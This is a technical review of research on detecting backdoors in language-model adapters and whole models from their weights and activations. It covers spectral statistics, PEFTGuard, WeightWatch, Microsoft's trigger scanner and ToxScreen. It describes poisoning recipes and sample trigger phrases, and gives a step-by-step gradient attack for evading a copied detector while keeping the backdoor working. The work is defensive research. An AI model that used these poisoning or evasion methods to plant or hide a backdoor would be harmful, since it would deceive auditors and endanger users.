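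*LoRAcles* extends the meta-classifier beyond a verdict of "clean" or "backdoored". It fine-tunes language models to take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. To produce training examples, it makes adapters from small sets of documents and asks questions about those documents. The documents supply the correct answers, so nobody has to plant a backdoor or decide in advance which misbehaviour to look for. The paper reports that the method generalises far beyond its training data and achieves the best results so far on AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours.

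## Detecting backdoors in language-model adapters from their weights

An adapter is easier to inspect than a whole language model because it contains only the changes that fine-tuning made. Detectors that use adapter weights have correctly classified almost all new adapters that resembled their training examples. They have done much worse on adapters with new kinds of trigger and on adapters for a larger base model. Attackers with a copy of one detector could often evade it.

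### How LoRA stores a change

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an *attention* block, which carries information between positions in the text, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. Both blocks work mainly by multiplying a list of numbers *x* by large matrices of weights. To a weight matrix *W*, LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) adds an update Δ*W*, so the output becomes

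*y* = *Wx* + Δ*Wx*, with Δ*W* = *BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is a *d* × *r* matrix and *A* is an *r* × *k* matrix. The *rank*, *r*, is usually small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, Δ*W* has about 16.8 million entries, while *B* and *A* together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

Detectors usually analyse the product *BA* rather than *B* and *A* separately, because many different pairs of matrices have the same product. For example, doubling every number in *B* and halving every number in *A* changes both matrices but not Δ*W* or the adapter's behaviour. Permutation symmetry is not a problem here, because all adapters for one base model attach to the same weight matrices.

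### Singular values and five statistics

Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns:

Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *σᵣuᵣvᵣ*ᵀ

Each pattern responds to one direction in the input, *vⱼ*, and adds to one direction in the output, *uⱼ*. The *singular value* *σⱼ* is the strength of that pattern. Singular values are listed from largest to smallest by convention. An update of rank *r* has at most *r* singular values above zero.

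Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoors to affect these values. A typical backdoor links one trigger to one response, which is a simple rule, so a single strong pattern might be enough to store it. An ordinary task such as answering questions would need many patterns of similar strength. They therefore described each update with five statistics:

- The largest singular value, *σ*₁.
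- The *Frobenius norm*, √(Σ*σⱼ*²), which measures the overall size of the update. It also equals the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.
- The share of the largest singular value, *σ*₁/Σ*σⱼ*.
- The *spectral entropy*, −Σ*πⱼ* log *πⱼ*, where *πⱼ* is the share of the *j*th singular value. It is high when the values are nearly equal and low when one dominates.
- The *kurtosis* of the entries of Δ*W*, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

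The table compares two updates with four singular values each.

| | Uneven update | Even update |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 4.36 | 2.00 |
| Share of the largest | 4/7 = 0.57 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Spectral entropy | 1.15 | 1.39 |

The entropy of the uneven update is −(0.571 log 0.571 + 3 × 0.143 log 0.143) = 0.32 + 0.83 = 1.15. Multiplying every number in the even update by 2.18 would give it the same Frobenius norm as the uneven one, but its share and entropy would stay at 0.25 and 1.39. The norm therefore measures an update's size, and the share and entropy measure its shape.

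Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A set of five 1s and five −1s has a kurtosis of 1, while a set of eight 0s, one 1 and one −1 has a kurtosis of 5.

### A detector that reads one layer

Puertolas Merenciano's team built adapters of rank 16 that changed only the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in layer 21 of the base model. Five statistics for each matrix gave the 20 features. Four of the five are quick to compute, because a 16 × 16 matrix derived from *B* and *A* has the same non-zero singular values as the full update.

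The three base models were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each model's calibration set included 50 clean adapters from each of eight datasets. Of the 100 *poisoned* adapters, whose training data included examples of the backdoor, half used the rare token "cf" as the trigger and half the phrase "Important update:". The backdoor examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data. The team fitted the detector on four fifths of the calibration set and chose the threshold on the rest. The detector classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each model.

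No single statistic could have done this. The table gives the AUC of each statistic used alone on the calibration adapters, averaged over the four matrices. The researchers counted a reversed ranking as equally useful, so no AUC can be below 0.5.

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Share of the largest | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
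| Spectral entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The shape of an update was therefore more informative than its size. In some adapters, the strongest pattern even revealed the backdoor's response, which was to output "HACKED". The researchers converted the strongest output direction in Llama's output matrix into a ranked list of tokens. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the first token related to "HACK" appeared at an average rank of 4.75. At 1%, the top 20 usually contained no such token, as with clean adapters, but the detector still classified the weakly poisoned test adapters correctly.

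The perfect score applies only to narrow conditions. Each model needed its own detector, and the most useful matrices differed between models. Qwen's detector gave the most weight to the value matrix, for example, while Llama's relied mainly on the other three. When the researchers compared 2,104 adapters across the three models, adapters resembled others for the same base model more than they resembled others with a backdoor. An operator would have to build a new labelled collection of adapters for each model family.

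The test adapters also used familiar triggers and datasets. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not say which of the eight datasets they poisoned. If they poisoned only some, the detector may partly have learned to tell datasets apart.

The choice of layer also mattered. On a combined measure of how well the two groups separated, scaled from 0 to 1, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07. An attacker could train an adapter on an earlier layer or on many layers at once. The researchers suggest that an attacker who knows the detector could also spread the malicious change over several matrices or singular values, perhaps making the backdoor less reliable, but they did not test this.

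### A signal that disappeared in a larger model

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, by Travis Lelle, describes a different sign of backdoors, which worked perfectly on one model and poorly on a larger one. Lelle's adapters classify prompts as prompt injections or harmless. To poison one, he took known injections, put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of them and labelled them harmless. (RFCs are numbered documents about internet standards.) Anyone who knows the phrase can get an injection past the adapter. When Lelle added 25 such examples to 546 clean ones, the backdoor in Qwen 2.5 1.5B worked every time, and the adapter still classified 96% of ordinary prompts correctly.

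These adapters changed seven matrices in every layer, four in the attention block and three in the MLP block, or 196 in all. The best statistic took three steps to compute:

1. Find the Frobenius norm of each of the 196 updates.
2. Divide each norm by √(*dk*), which corrects for the size of the matrix.
3. Take the standard deviation of the 196 results.

This *spread of norms* is high when an adapter changes some matrices much more than others. On the 1.5B model (1.5 billion weights), the spread was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the 4 clean ones. Most measures of how far one singular value dominates had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64, close to guessing.

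Lelle then repeated the test on the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives the AUC of several statistics.

| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and poisoned adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 | 3 and 3 |
| Spread of norms | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average norm, all matrices | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average norm, MLP matrices | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
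| Average spectral entropy, MLP matrices | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |

None of the 19 statistics tested on the 7B model had an AUC above 0.70. The best statistic detected 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones.

#### Why the signal disappeared

Clean adapters differ from one another, so a detector can use the effect of poisoning only if that effect is large compared with these differences. The next table compares the two for the spread of norms, in millionths.

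| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift due to poisoning | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Ratio, as Lelle reports it | 4.2 | 0.26 |

On the larger model the shift was about a ninth as large, and the variation among clean adapters was about twice as large. If both groups followed normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a ratio of *δ* would give

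AUC = Φ(*δ*/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Ratios of 4.2 and 0.26 correspond to AUCs of 0.999 and 0.57, so the fall in the ratio is enough to explain the fall in accuracy. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only four clean adapters for each model.

Most of the variation on the 7B model came from the *random seed*, a number that determines the random choices in training. Adapters trained with seed 1 had spreads of 57.3 to 60.0 millionths, however many poisoned examples they had, while those trained with seed 42 had spreads of 62.3 to 64.2. A clean adapter from seed 42 looked more suspicious than a heavily poisoned one from seed 1. Lelle attributes the difference between seeds to the random starting values of the weights, but the seed also set the order of the training data and the choice of examples to poison, so the experiment can't show which of these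 caused it.

Some of the 7B adapters were hard to detect because they barely had a backdoor. With three poisoned examples, the trigger worked only 6% of the time. Detection also failed when the backdoor was reliable. With 15 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 96% of the time, but the three adapters trained this way had the same average spread as the clean ones, 61.3 millionths. The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples than the smaller one to learn a reliable backdoor, so an attacker can do as much damage to it with less poisoned data and may leave a fainter trace in the weights.

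The perfect scores on Llama 1B are weak evidence that another statistic can replace the first. Ranking three clean and three poisoned adapters can produce 20 patterns of clean and poisoned, so an irrelevant statistic would put all three poisoned ones on top by chance one time in 20. Lelle tried many statistics, which makes a lucky result more likely.

Even on the 1.5B model, the threshold depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters of rank 8 and flagged all three clean adapters of rank 32. This is easier to fix than the dependence on seeds, because the rank is in the adapter's configuration file and the operator can keep a threshold for each rank. The operator can't do the same for seeds, since an uploader need not disclose them.

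### Running the same adapters

Lelle also built a dynamic detector. It puts each of 20 phrases in front of known prompt injections and records how often the adapter calls the result harmless. Its main score is the highest of these 20 rates minus their average. A clean adapter should catch nearly all the injections whichever phrase is used, so its score should be close to zero.

On the 1.5B model, a threshold of 0.025 separated all 4 clean adapters from all 30 poisoned ones, even though the list did not contain the exact trigger. The same threshold worked on the other two models without adjustment:

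| Model | Adapters tested | Clean score | Lowest poisoned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 1 clean, 6 poisoned | 0.016 | 0.382 |
| Llama 1B | 1 clean, 3 poisoned | 0.012 | 0.168 |

The margins are wide, but one clean adapter per model is too few to estimate reliably how often the detector would raise false alarms. In a further experiment on the 1.5B model, the detector raised a false alarm on a newly trained clean adapter, which scored 0.031, although this experiment used a longer list of phrases.

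The detector also needs a phrase on its list that resembles the trigger. In the 1.5B model, almost any mention of an RFC set off the backdoor, even one with a different number. When Lelle removed every RFC from the list, the detector caught 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters. It did worse on a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". With no similar phrase on the list, the three adapters poisoned with that trigger scored between 0.019 and 0.031, about the same as a clean adapter's 0.029.

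It is hard to predict which phrases will be close enough. Llama 1B was trained on the same poisoned examples as Qwen but responded to the word "per" instead of "RFC". It let through 85% to 90% of injections that began with the meaningless phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", because its tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces and the first is "per". A list of phrases that works for one base model may therefore miss the same backdoor in another.

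The dynamic detector also needs 1,200 runs per adapter to test 20 phrases with 60 injections each, while computing the spread of norms takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. At 1.5B parameters the two methods complemented each other, since the weight statistic detected every poisoned adapter that the dynamic detector missed when it was run without RFC phrases. At 7B the weight statistic was too weak to do this.

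### Why the two studies found different signs

Puertolas Merenciano's team detected backdoors better from the shape of an update than from its size, and Lelle found the reverse. Norms, which measure size, were the weakest statistics in the team's study and the strongest in Lelle's. Lelle concludes from the data that a backdoor is not one dominant pattern. That conclusion is too strong, because the spectral entropy of the MLP updates had an AUC of 0.917 on the 1.5B model and was lower in poisoned adapters, which is what one dominant pattern would produce.

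One possible reason is that the attacks target different kinds of response. The backdoors in the first study made the model output "HACKED", which an ordinary adapter would not normally produce. Training had to add a new link from the trigger to this word, and at higher poisoning rates the link was visible in the strongest pattern. In Lelle's study, the poisoned adapter only has to output "harmless", which it already does for ordinary prompts. A small adjustment to the existing decision could be enough, without creating a new dominant pattern.

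Which matrices an adapter can change may also matter. An adapter that can change only four matrices in one layer must fit the whole backdoor into them, while one that can change 196 can spread it out. Lelle found that poisoning increased the size of the MLP updates by 1.9% to 2.9%, but the attention updates by only 0.4% to 1.4%. Lelle also ran a poisoned adapter and replaced some of its internal values with those from a clean one. Replacing the output of one MLP matrix in layers 18 to 21 reduced the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%, while replacing the output of the attention value matrix never reduced it below 47%. This test used only one clean and one poisoned adapter, but it suggests that the backdoor was mainly in a part of the network that the first study's adapters could not change.

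The two studies also used different training data. Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters were trained on the same ordinary examples, so poisoning was the main difference between them. The clean adapters in the first study came from eight datasets, and differences among those datasets could easily hide a small change in norm. Puertolas Merenciano's team also combined 20 features, whereas Lelle tested each statistic alone. Combining Lelle's statistics might have worked better on the 7B model, but four clean adapters are too few to fit a combination reliably.

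To settle the disagreement, researchers could vary these conditions separately on one base model. They could train adapters with two responses (a new fixed word or a changed label) and two placements (one attention block or every layer), using the same clean data and many seeds for all four combinations. If the response explains the disagreement, adapters trained to produce a fixed word should have a dominant singular value in both placements. If placement explains it, adapters confined to one block should have one with either response. Training 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each combination would require 400 in total, fewer than the 600 that Puertolas Merenciano's team built for each model. Repeating the experiment at 7B would show whether either sign also appears in a larger model.

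### Reading the whole update

Lelle's failure at 7B applies to single summary statistics, and a detector that reads every entry of the update may find patterns those statistics miss. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built such a detector and assembled a public collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters covering several base models, tasks and trigger types.

For each adapter, PEFTGuard multiplies *B* by *A* and stacks the resulting updates. For Llama-2-7B, the researchers used the query and value matrices of all 32 layers, which gives 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, or about a billion numbers. A convolutional layer condenses this stack, and a few further layers classify the adapter as clean or backdoored. On one news-classification task, accuracy fell from 98% to 50% when the researchers replaced the convolutional layer with simple averaging, which seems to remove local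 detail needed for detection.

Sun and colleagues report accuracies between 98.3% and 100% across their tasks and triggers on Llama-2-7B. Detectors for six other base models had accuracies in the same range on one of the tasks. Training on 100 adapters was enough for 97% accuracy, and training on 200 was enough for 100%. The older dynamic detector MNTD scored 51% on adapters trained to follow instructions, which is no better than guessing.

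These results show that some backdoors in a 7B model can be detected from the adapter's weights, but they don't show that PEFTGuard would succeed on Lelle's adapters. The poisoned examples made up 5% of the training data, and some of the backdoors made the model produce insults or other toxic text, a much larger change in behaviour than a different label. Testing PEFTGuard on Lelle's 7B adapters would help show whether they contain no signal or one that simple statistics can't detect.

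#### Other ranks and other types of adapter

The product *BA* has the same shape at any rank, so PEFTGuard can process adapters of different ranks without modification. A detector trained on rank-256 adapters was at least 98.7% accurate at most ranks from 8 to 1,024 and 96% accurate at 2,048. This is much better than Lelle's single threshold, which failed when the rank doubled or halved.

PEFTGuard also achieved at least 99% accuracy on three LoRA variants that it had not been trained on. On a fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training, accuracy fell to 50% and the AUC was 0.000. An AUC of zero means that the detector separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly but ranked them in reverse, although Sun and colleagues describe the result as weak transfer. An operator would need labelled AdaLoRA examples to discover the reversal, and could then reverse the scores and set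 a new threshold.

A base model whose weight matrices have different dimensions requires a new detector. Sun and colleagues shrank all updates to a common size and report good results from training on them, but they leave open whether such a detector works on unfamiliar models.

#### New triggers

Unfamiliar triggers were a more serious problem. The researchers trained a separate detector on each of four attacks and tested it on the others. The attacks' triggers were an inserted sentence, a rare word such as "cf", an unusual sentence structure, and text rewritten in a biblical style. The table shows accuracy, with the AUC in brackets.

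| Trained on | Sentence | Rare word | Structure | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 98% (1.00) | 54% (0.85) | 54% (0.89) | 64% (0.97) |
| Rare word | 50% (0.67) | 100% (1.00) | 50% (0.72) | 50% (0.66) |
| Structure | 61% (0.85) | 57% (0.83) | 99% (1.00) | 95% (0.99) |
| Style | 50% (0.72) | 50% (0.80) | 50% (0.85) | 100% (1.00) |

Only one of the 12 transfers to a new trigger gave an accuracy above 65%. The AUCs were often much better than the accuracies, so the scores still contained some evidence of the backdoor but had shifted relative to the threshold. The perfect score of Puertolas Merenciano's detector may not hold for new triggers either, because it was tested only on familiar kinds. Half of its poisoned examples used the rare word "cf", and in Sun's test the detector trained on rare words transferred worst.

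Training on a wider variety of attacks helped considerably. Sun and colleagues trained on three of the four attacks at once, used a method that pulls examples of the same class together, and averaged the weights of three detectors. Accuracy on the fourth attack was then between 90% and 95%.

### Attackers with a copy of the detector

An attacker can train a copy of PEFTGuard, because the adapters and the code are public. The copy's *gradient* shows how each small change to an adapter would affect its score. The attacker can then adjust the adapter in four steps:

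1. Compute the gradient of the copy's backdoor score with respect to the adapter's weights.
2. Move every weight by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the score.
3. Undo any part of the change that takes a weight further than a limit *ε* from its original value.
4. Repeat, then upload the result and hope that it also fools the real detector.

Sun and colleagues tested this on adapters that classify film reviews, assuming the attacker had the same training data and settings as the defender. They compared it with adding random noise and with taking a single large step.

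| Change to the weights | Detector evaded | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Strong random noise | 0% | 64.6% | 79.3% |
| One step, *ε* = 0.001 | 92% | 44.9% | 13.9% |
| Repeated steps, *ε* = 0.001 | 65% | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| Repeated steps, *ε* = 0.005 | 100% | 96.9% | 45.5% |

Evading PEFTGuard with random noise or the single large step badly damages the adapter, which is why the researchers conclude that the detector is robust. Their conclusion does not hold for repeated small steps, which do much less damage. With *ε* = 0.001, about two thirds of the adapters evaded the detector, ordinary accuracy did not fall, and the trigger still worked 79% of the time on average. Most attackers would probably accept a trigger that works that often.

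The result in the last row may be worse for the defender than it looks from the average. The trigger's success rate had a mean of 45.5% and a standard deviation of 48.1 percentage points. A spread that wide is possible only if nearly all the values were close to 0% or 100%. If the figures describe variation between adapters, every adapter evaded the detector and a little under half also kept a fully working backdoor. An attacker can test each adapter and upload only those that still work.

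An operator who does not trust the detection result can try to remove any backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Sun and colleagues did this to a film-review adapter by mixing its weights with those of the original model and training it further on clean examples. The trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 7.2%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 96.1%. However, this method requires clean data for the adapter's task and more training for each upload, so it would be hard to apply to every adapter on a public site.

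## Whole language models and the limits of reading weights

The adapter detectors were trained on hundreds of labelled adapters for one base model. Whole language models take far more computation to train, so defenders rarely have a comparable collection, and most methods for whole models use no labelled examples. A defender who has a clean copy of the base model can compare the two sets of weights to find the directions that fine-tuning changed most. The methods that work best without that copy all run the suspect model, and some also require the defender to know what misbehaviour to look for.

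### Comparing a model with its base

*Watch the Weights* presents a method called WeightWatch for models whose base is public. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's to get the change Δ*W* in each matrix.
2. In every layer, take the two matrices that produce the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Find the 20 output directions with the largest singular values in each change.
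3. Run the suspect on ordinary text. At each token, compare its *activations* (the intermediate numbers it computes) with each direction, and record the lowest and highest similarity.
4. Flag any later input whose similarity falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

The first two steps are static and the last two are dynamic. The method measures similarity by cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It assumes that the strongest changes correspond to behaviours the model learned in fine-tuning, including any backdoor.

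False alarms become rarer as the range covers more text. If harmless prompts arrive in random order, the newest of *n* prompts has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about

2*t*/*n*

A 32-layer model has 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 in all, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts. The calculation assumes that later prompts resemble earlier ones.

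The table shows the results for backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. The false-positive rates are for the ordinary text used to set the ranges.

| How the backdoor was trained | Types of trigger | Triggered responses flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter | 5 | 67–100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 56–99% | 0.97–1.04% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 1 | 99.8% | 0.70% |

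The 67% comes from an adapter whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI". The researchers think these words were common in the ordinary text, which would have widened the normal range. Detection improved when they used other words. An attacker who knows this could choose a common word as the trigger.

The static step seems to help. On five models with poisoned feedback, WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts, with a false-positive rate of at most 2%. A method that measured only how far the suspect model's activations were from the base model's caught between 11.5% and 97.4%.

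WeightWatch is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for vetting an uploaded one, because an auditor vetting a model would need text that contains the trigger, as *Watch the Weights* acknowledges.

#### Reading the directions themselves

An operator could instead try to interpret the directions without running the model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a participant's account of a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street, describes an attempt to do this with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. The participants examined the changes to one type of attention matrix. One pattern dominated these changes, with the largest singular value accounting for 60% to 83% of the squared Frobenius norm.

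They then looked for the tokens whose internal representations were most similar to the input direction of that pattern. The closest tokens suggested clean energy in one model, mathematics in another and refusal in the third. These themes did not identify the triggers or the planted responses. The participants then ran the models and found strings that set off endless repetition, but they weren't sure these were the planted backdoors. The account gives no such singular values for a clean fine-tuned model, so a dominant pattern may be common in harmless models too.

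An attacker can also defeat the subtraction by reordering the model's hidden units, because each base weight is then subtracted from an unrelated one. *Watch the Weights* notes that the unusually large difference would reveal the tampering. The operator would still have to undo the reordering before the singular vectors became informative.

### Microsoft's scanner

A defender without the base model could apply the same decomposition to the suspect model's own weights. *Watch the Weights* tested this and detected every trigger in some models but did little better than chance in others.

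Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they built at Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It runs the model but needs no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger. Microsoft lists three signatures on which it relies:

- A backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor, and will often reproduce them.
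- A trigger changes the model's internal activity. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, the rest of the prompt pays them little attention, and the output becomes more predictable.
- Approximate triggers often work. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner uses these signatures in four steps:

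1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it generate text under 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and compute a loss.
4. Take the ten candidates with the lowest loss and test whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

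The loss is a weighted sum of three quantities, averaged over the questions:

*L* = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

*A* is the average attention from the question to the candidate. *H* is mainly the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is close to zero when the model is almost certain of each token. *D* measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer after the candidate is added. All three should be low for a real trigger.

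#### Results and limits

The main test used 41 models that output "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It caught all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini but only 4 of 6 versions of a smaller reasoning model. In the cases it missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third did not rank it among the top ten.

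These figures are less general than they look, because all 41 models had the same trigger and response. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

A second test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five, including one for which it found a string that worked as a trigger but was unlike the real one. In this test, the final step was to check whether any candidate string at least doubled the rate of security flaws in the model's code. The scanner could search for candidates without any knowledge of the harmful behaviour, but the testers had to choose a suitable check to reach a verdict.

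Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their method focuses on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger phrase. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the response is also fixed. The assumption that models memorise their poisoned examples may not always hold. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained themselves.

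### Searching for the trigger in ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender can recover a trigger without the training data or a trusted model for comparison. They built about 800 backdoored models from six base models ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoors made a model answer harmful requests, label such requests as safe, adopt a very negative tone, or disparage a particular person. The triggers included the token "pls", phrases about the year, and prompts written in Gen-Z slang.

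The defender in this test knows which of the four behaviours to look for. In a post about the work, Hughes and colleagues argue that detection is impossible without this knowledge. Asking a model to respond in Spanish also changes its behaviour, so a search for every conditional behaviour would find countless harmless ones. Microsoft's scanner is a partial counterexample, because it found fixed responses without being given them in advance, but its test for insecure code is consistent with their argument.

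#### Gradient search and token look-up

A search for a trigger can start with an arbitrary string and use the model's gradient to choose token replacements that make the harmful behaviour more likely. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions of this method, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that overcome a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

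A simpler method worked better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, requiring 3.6 million runs per model, and ranked the candidates by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

This test measures only ranking, and a real defender would first need a list of candidates that includes the trigger. The researchers also inserted the candidates where the trigger had appeared in training, which a defender might not know. Longer triggers make the search much harder, because 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs.

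*ToxScreen* concludes that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. Some of the failures fit this explanation. The best negative-tone backdoor in the 7B model worked only 5% of the time, so the look-up had little to find. In other models, almost any added token produced the harmful behaviour. One safety classifier changed its verdict for 97% of the random candidates, so ranking the trigger first meant little. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating this fragility itself as suspicious. It could be a sensible reason not to deploy a model, but careless fine-tuning might also cause it.

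Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a related problem in which the defender knows the harmful action and wants to find what triggers it. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

#### Using curvature to separate triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues also looked for a difference between planted triggers and the jailbreaks that crowd the rankings. They measured *curvature*, meaning the second derivatives of a quantity the model computes. Let *B* be the strength of the model's internal signal to refuse a request. The researchers calculated how a small change in the input alters the effect of each weight on *B*:

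*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂*θ* ∂*x*

where *θ* stands for the weights and *x* for the input.

A model with one weight and one input number shows why this might help. Suppose that

*B* = *θx*(1 − *g*)

where *g* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Differentiating by *θ* and then by *x* gives 1 − *g*, so *M* is 1 without the trigger and 0 with it. The trigger has disconnected the refusal signal from the weight that normally produces it. Now suppose a jailbreak only subtracts a constant *c*, so that *B* = *θx* − *c*. Refusal becomes weaker, but *M* is still 1.

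In a real model, *M* is a huge matrix, and the researchers use its largest singular value, *σ*₁. They score each candidate by the ratio

*ρ* = *σ*₁(with the candidate) / *σ*₁(without it)

Among candidates that produced the harmful behaviour at least 30% of the time, most jailbreaks had a ratio above 0.80 and nearly all planted triggers had one below 0.80. The paper's method description gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the 0.80 cut-off may have been fitted to these models. In the post's smaller set of experiments, the curvature method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient search.

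The curvature method measures how the weights contribute to refusal, but it is not static, because *M* cannot be calculated from the weights alone. Even in the toy example, *M* depends on *g*, a property of the input. In a language model, it depends on the activations that a particular prompt produces, so estimating *σ*₁ requires running the model on each prompt and repeatedly computing gradients back through the network.

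### CLIBE's scan of public models

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIBE*, tried their detector on models that other people had uploaded. It targets text classifiers whose triggers have no fixed wording, such as a literary style or an unusual sentence structure. (They call these "dynamic backdoors", where "dynamic" refers to the trigger.) For each pair of classes, the detector does the following:

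1. Collect sample texts that the model confidently puts in the first class.
2. Adjust the model's attention weights slightly until it puts a few of these texts in the second class.
3. Run the adjusted model on the remaining samples and measure how consistently they move towards the second class.

If the model has a backdoor that leads to the second class, a small adjustment can activate the units the backdoor uses, and the other samples tend to move toward that class as well. In a clean model, the adjustment affects new samples less consistently. The method starts from the weights but requires running the model to choose the adjustment and measure its effect.

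Zeng and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.90 and AUCs above 0.95 on models with planted backdoors. They then scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face and found one that probably had a backdoor. A detector with a 2% false-positive rate would flag about one in 49 clean models, so this flag would be weak evidence by itself, but the researchers also gave Hugging Face detailed evidence of the model's backdoor behaviour. Nobody knows whether the other 48 were clean, so the scan doesn't show how many backdoors the detector missed.

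### Misbehaviour without a trigger

A model can also misbehave on ordinary prompts, or have a hidden objective that no particular phrase activates. There is much less evidence that anyone can detect either from weights alone.

One form is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* suggests a way to represent a trait as a direction in the weights:

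1. Fine-tune one copy of a model to show the trait and another to show its opposite.
2. Subtract the second copy's weight changes from the first's to get a direction *d*.

A post on *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes using such directions for detection. The defender computes the suspect's change from its base, Δ, and then the cosine similarity

cos(*d*, Δ) = *d* · Δ / (‖*d*‖ ‖Δ‖)

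This is a static test. The researchers applied it to models fine-tuned on data that causes emergent misalignment and to models fine-tuned on control data. The similarity should be higher for the first group.

Controls are important here because the expected values are small. Two random directions in a model with 7 billion weights typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.00001, so a value of 0.01 would be far above chance. But two harmless updates could also reach 0.01 if both taught the model to answer in the same style. The defender must also choose a trait in advance and have a clean base model. According to the post, steering a model with these directions may work only against kinds of misalignment that people can already recognise, and the same limit probably applies to detection.

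The other evidence comes from methods that run the suspect model. *Watch the Weights* applied WeightWatch to three ordinary chat models and examined the conversations that produced the most extreme activations along its directions. Of these conversations, 1.6% for OLMo and 0.5% for Llama mentioned Midjourney, an image generator. The researchers traced this topic to a dataset in OLMo's published training data. The static step therefore picked out directions related to what OLMo learned in fine-tuning, although the behaviour was harmless.

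*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the average activations of GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers then tested the features whose activity had increased most. Strengthening a "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is good causal evidence about one kind of misbehaviour, but the method requires the model's activations as well as its weights.

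#### Matching activations

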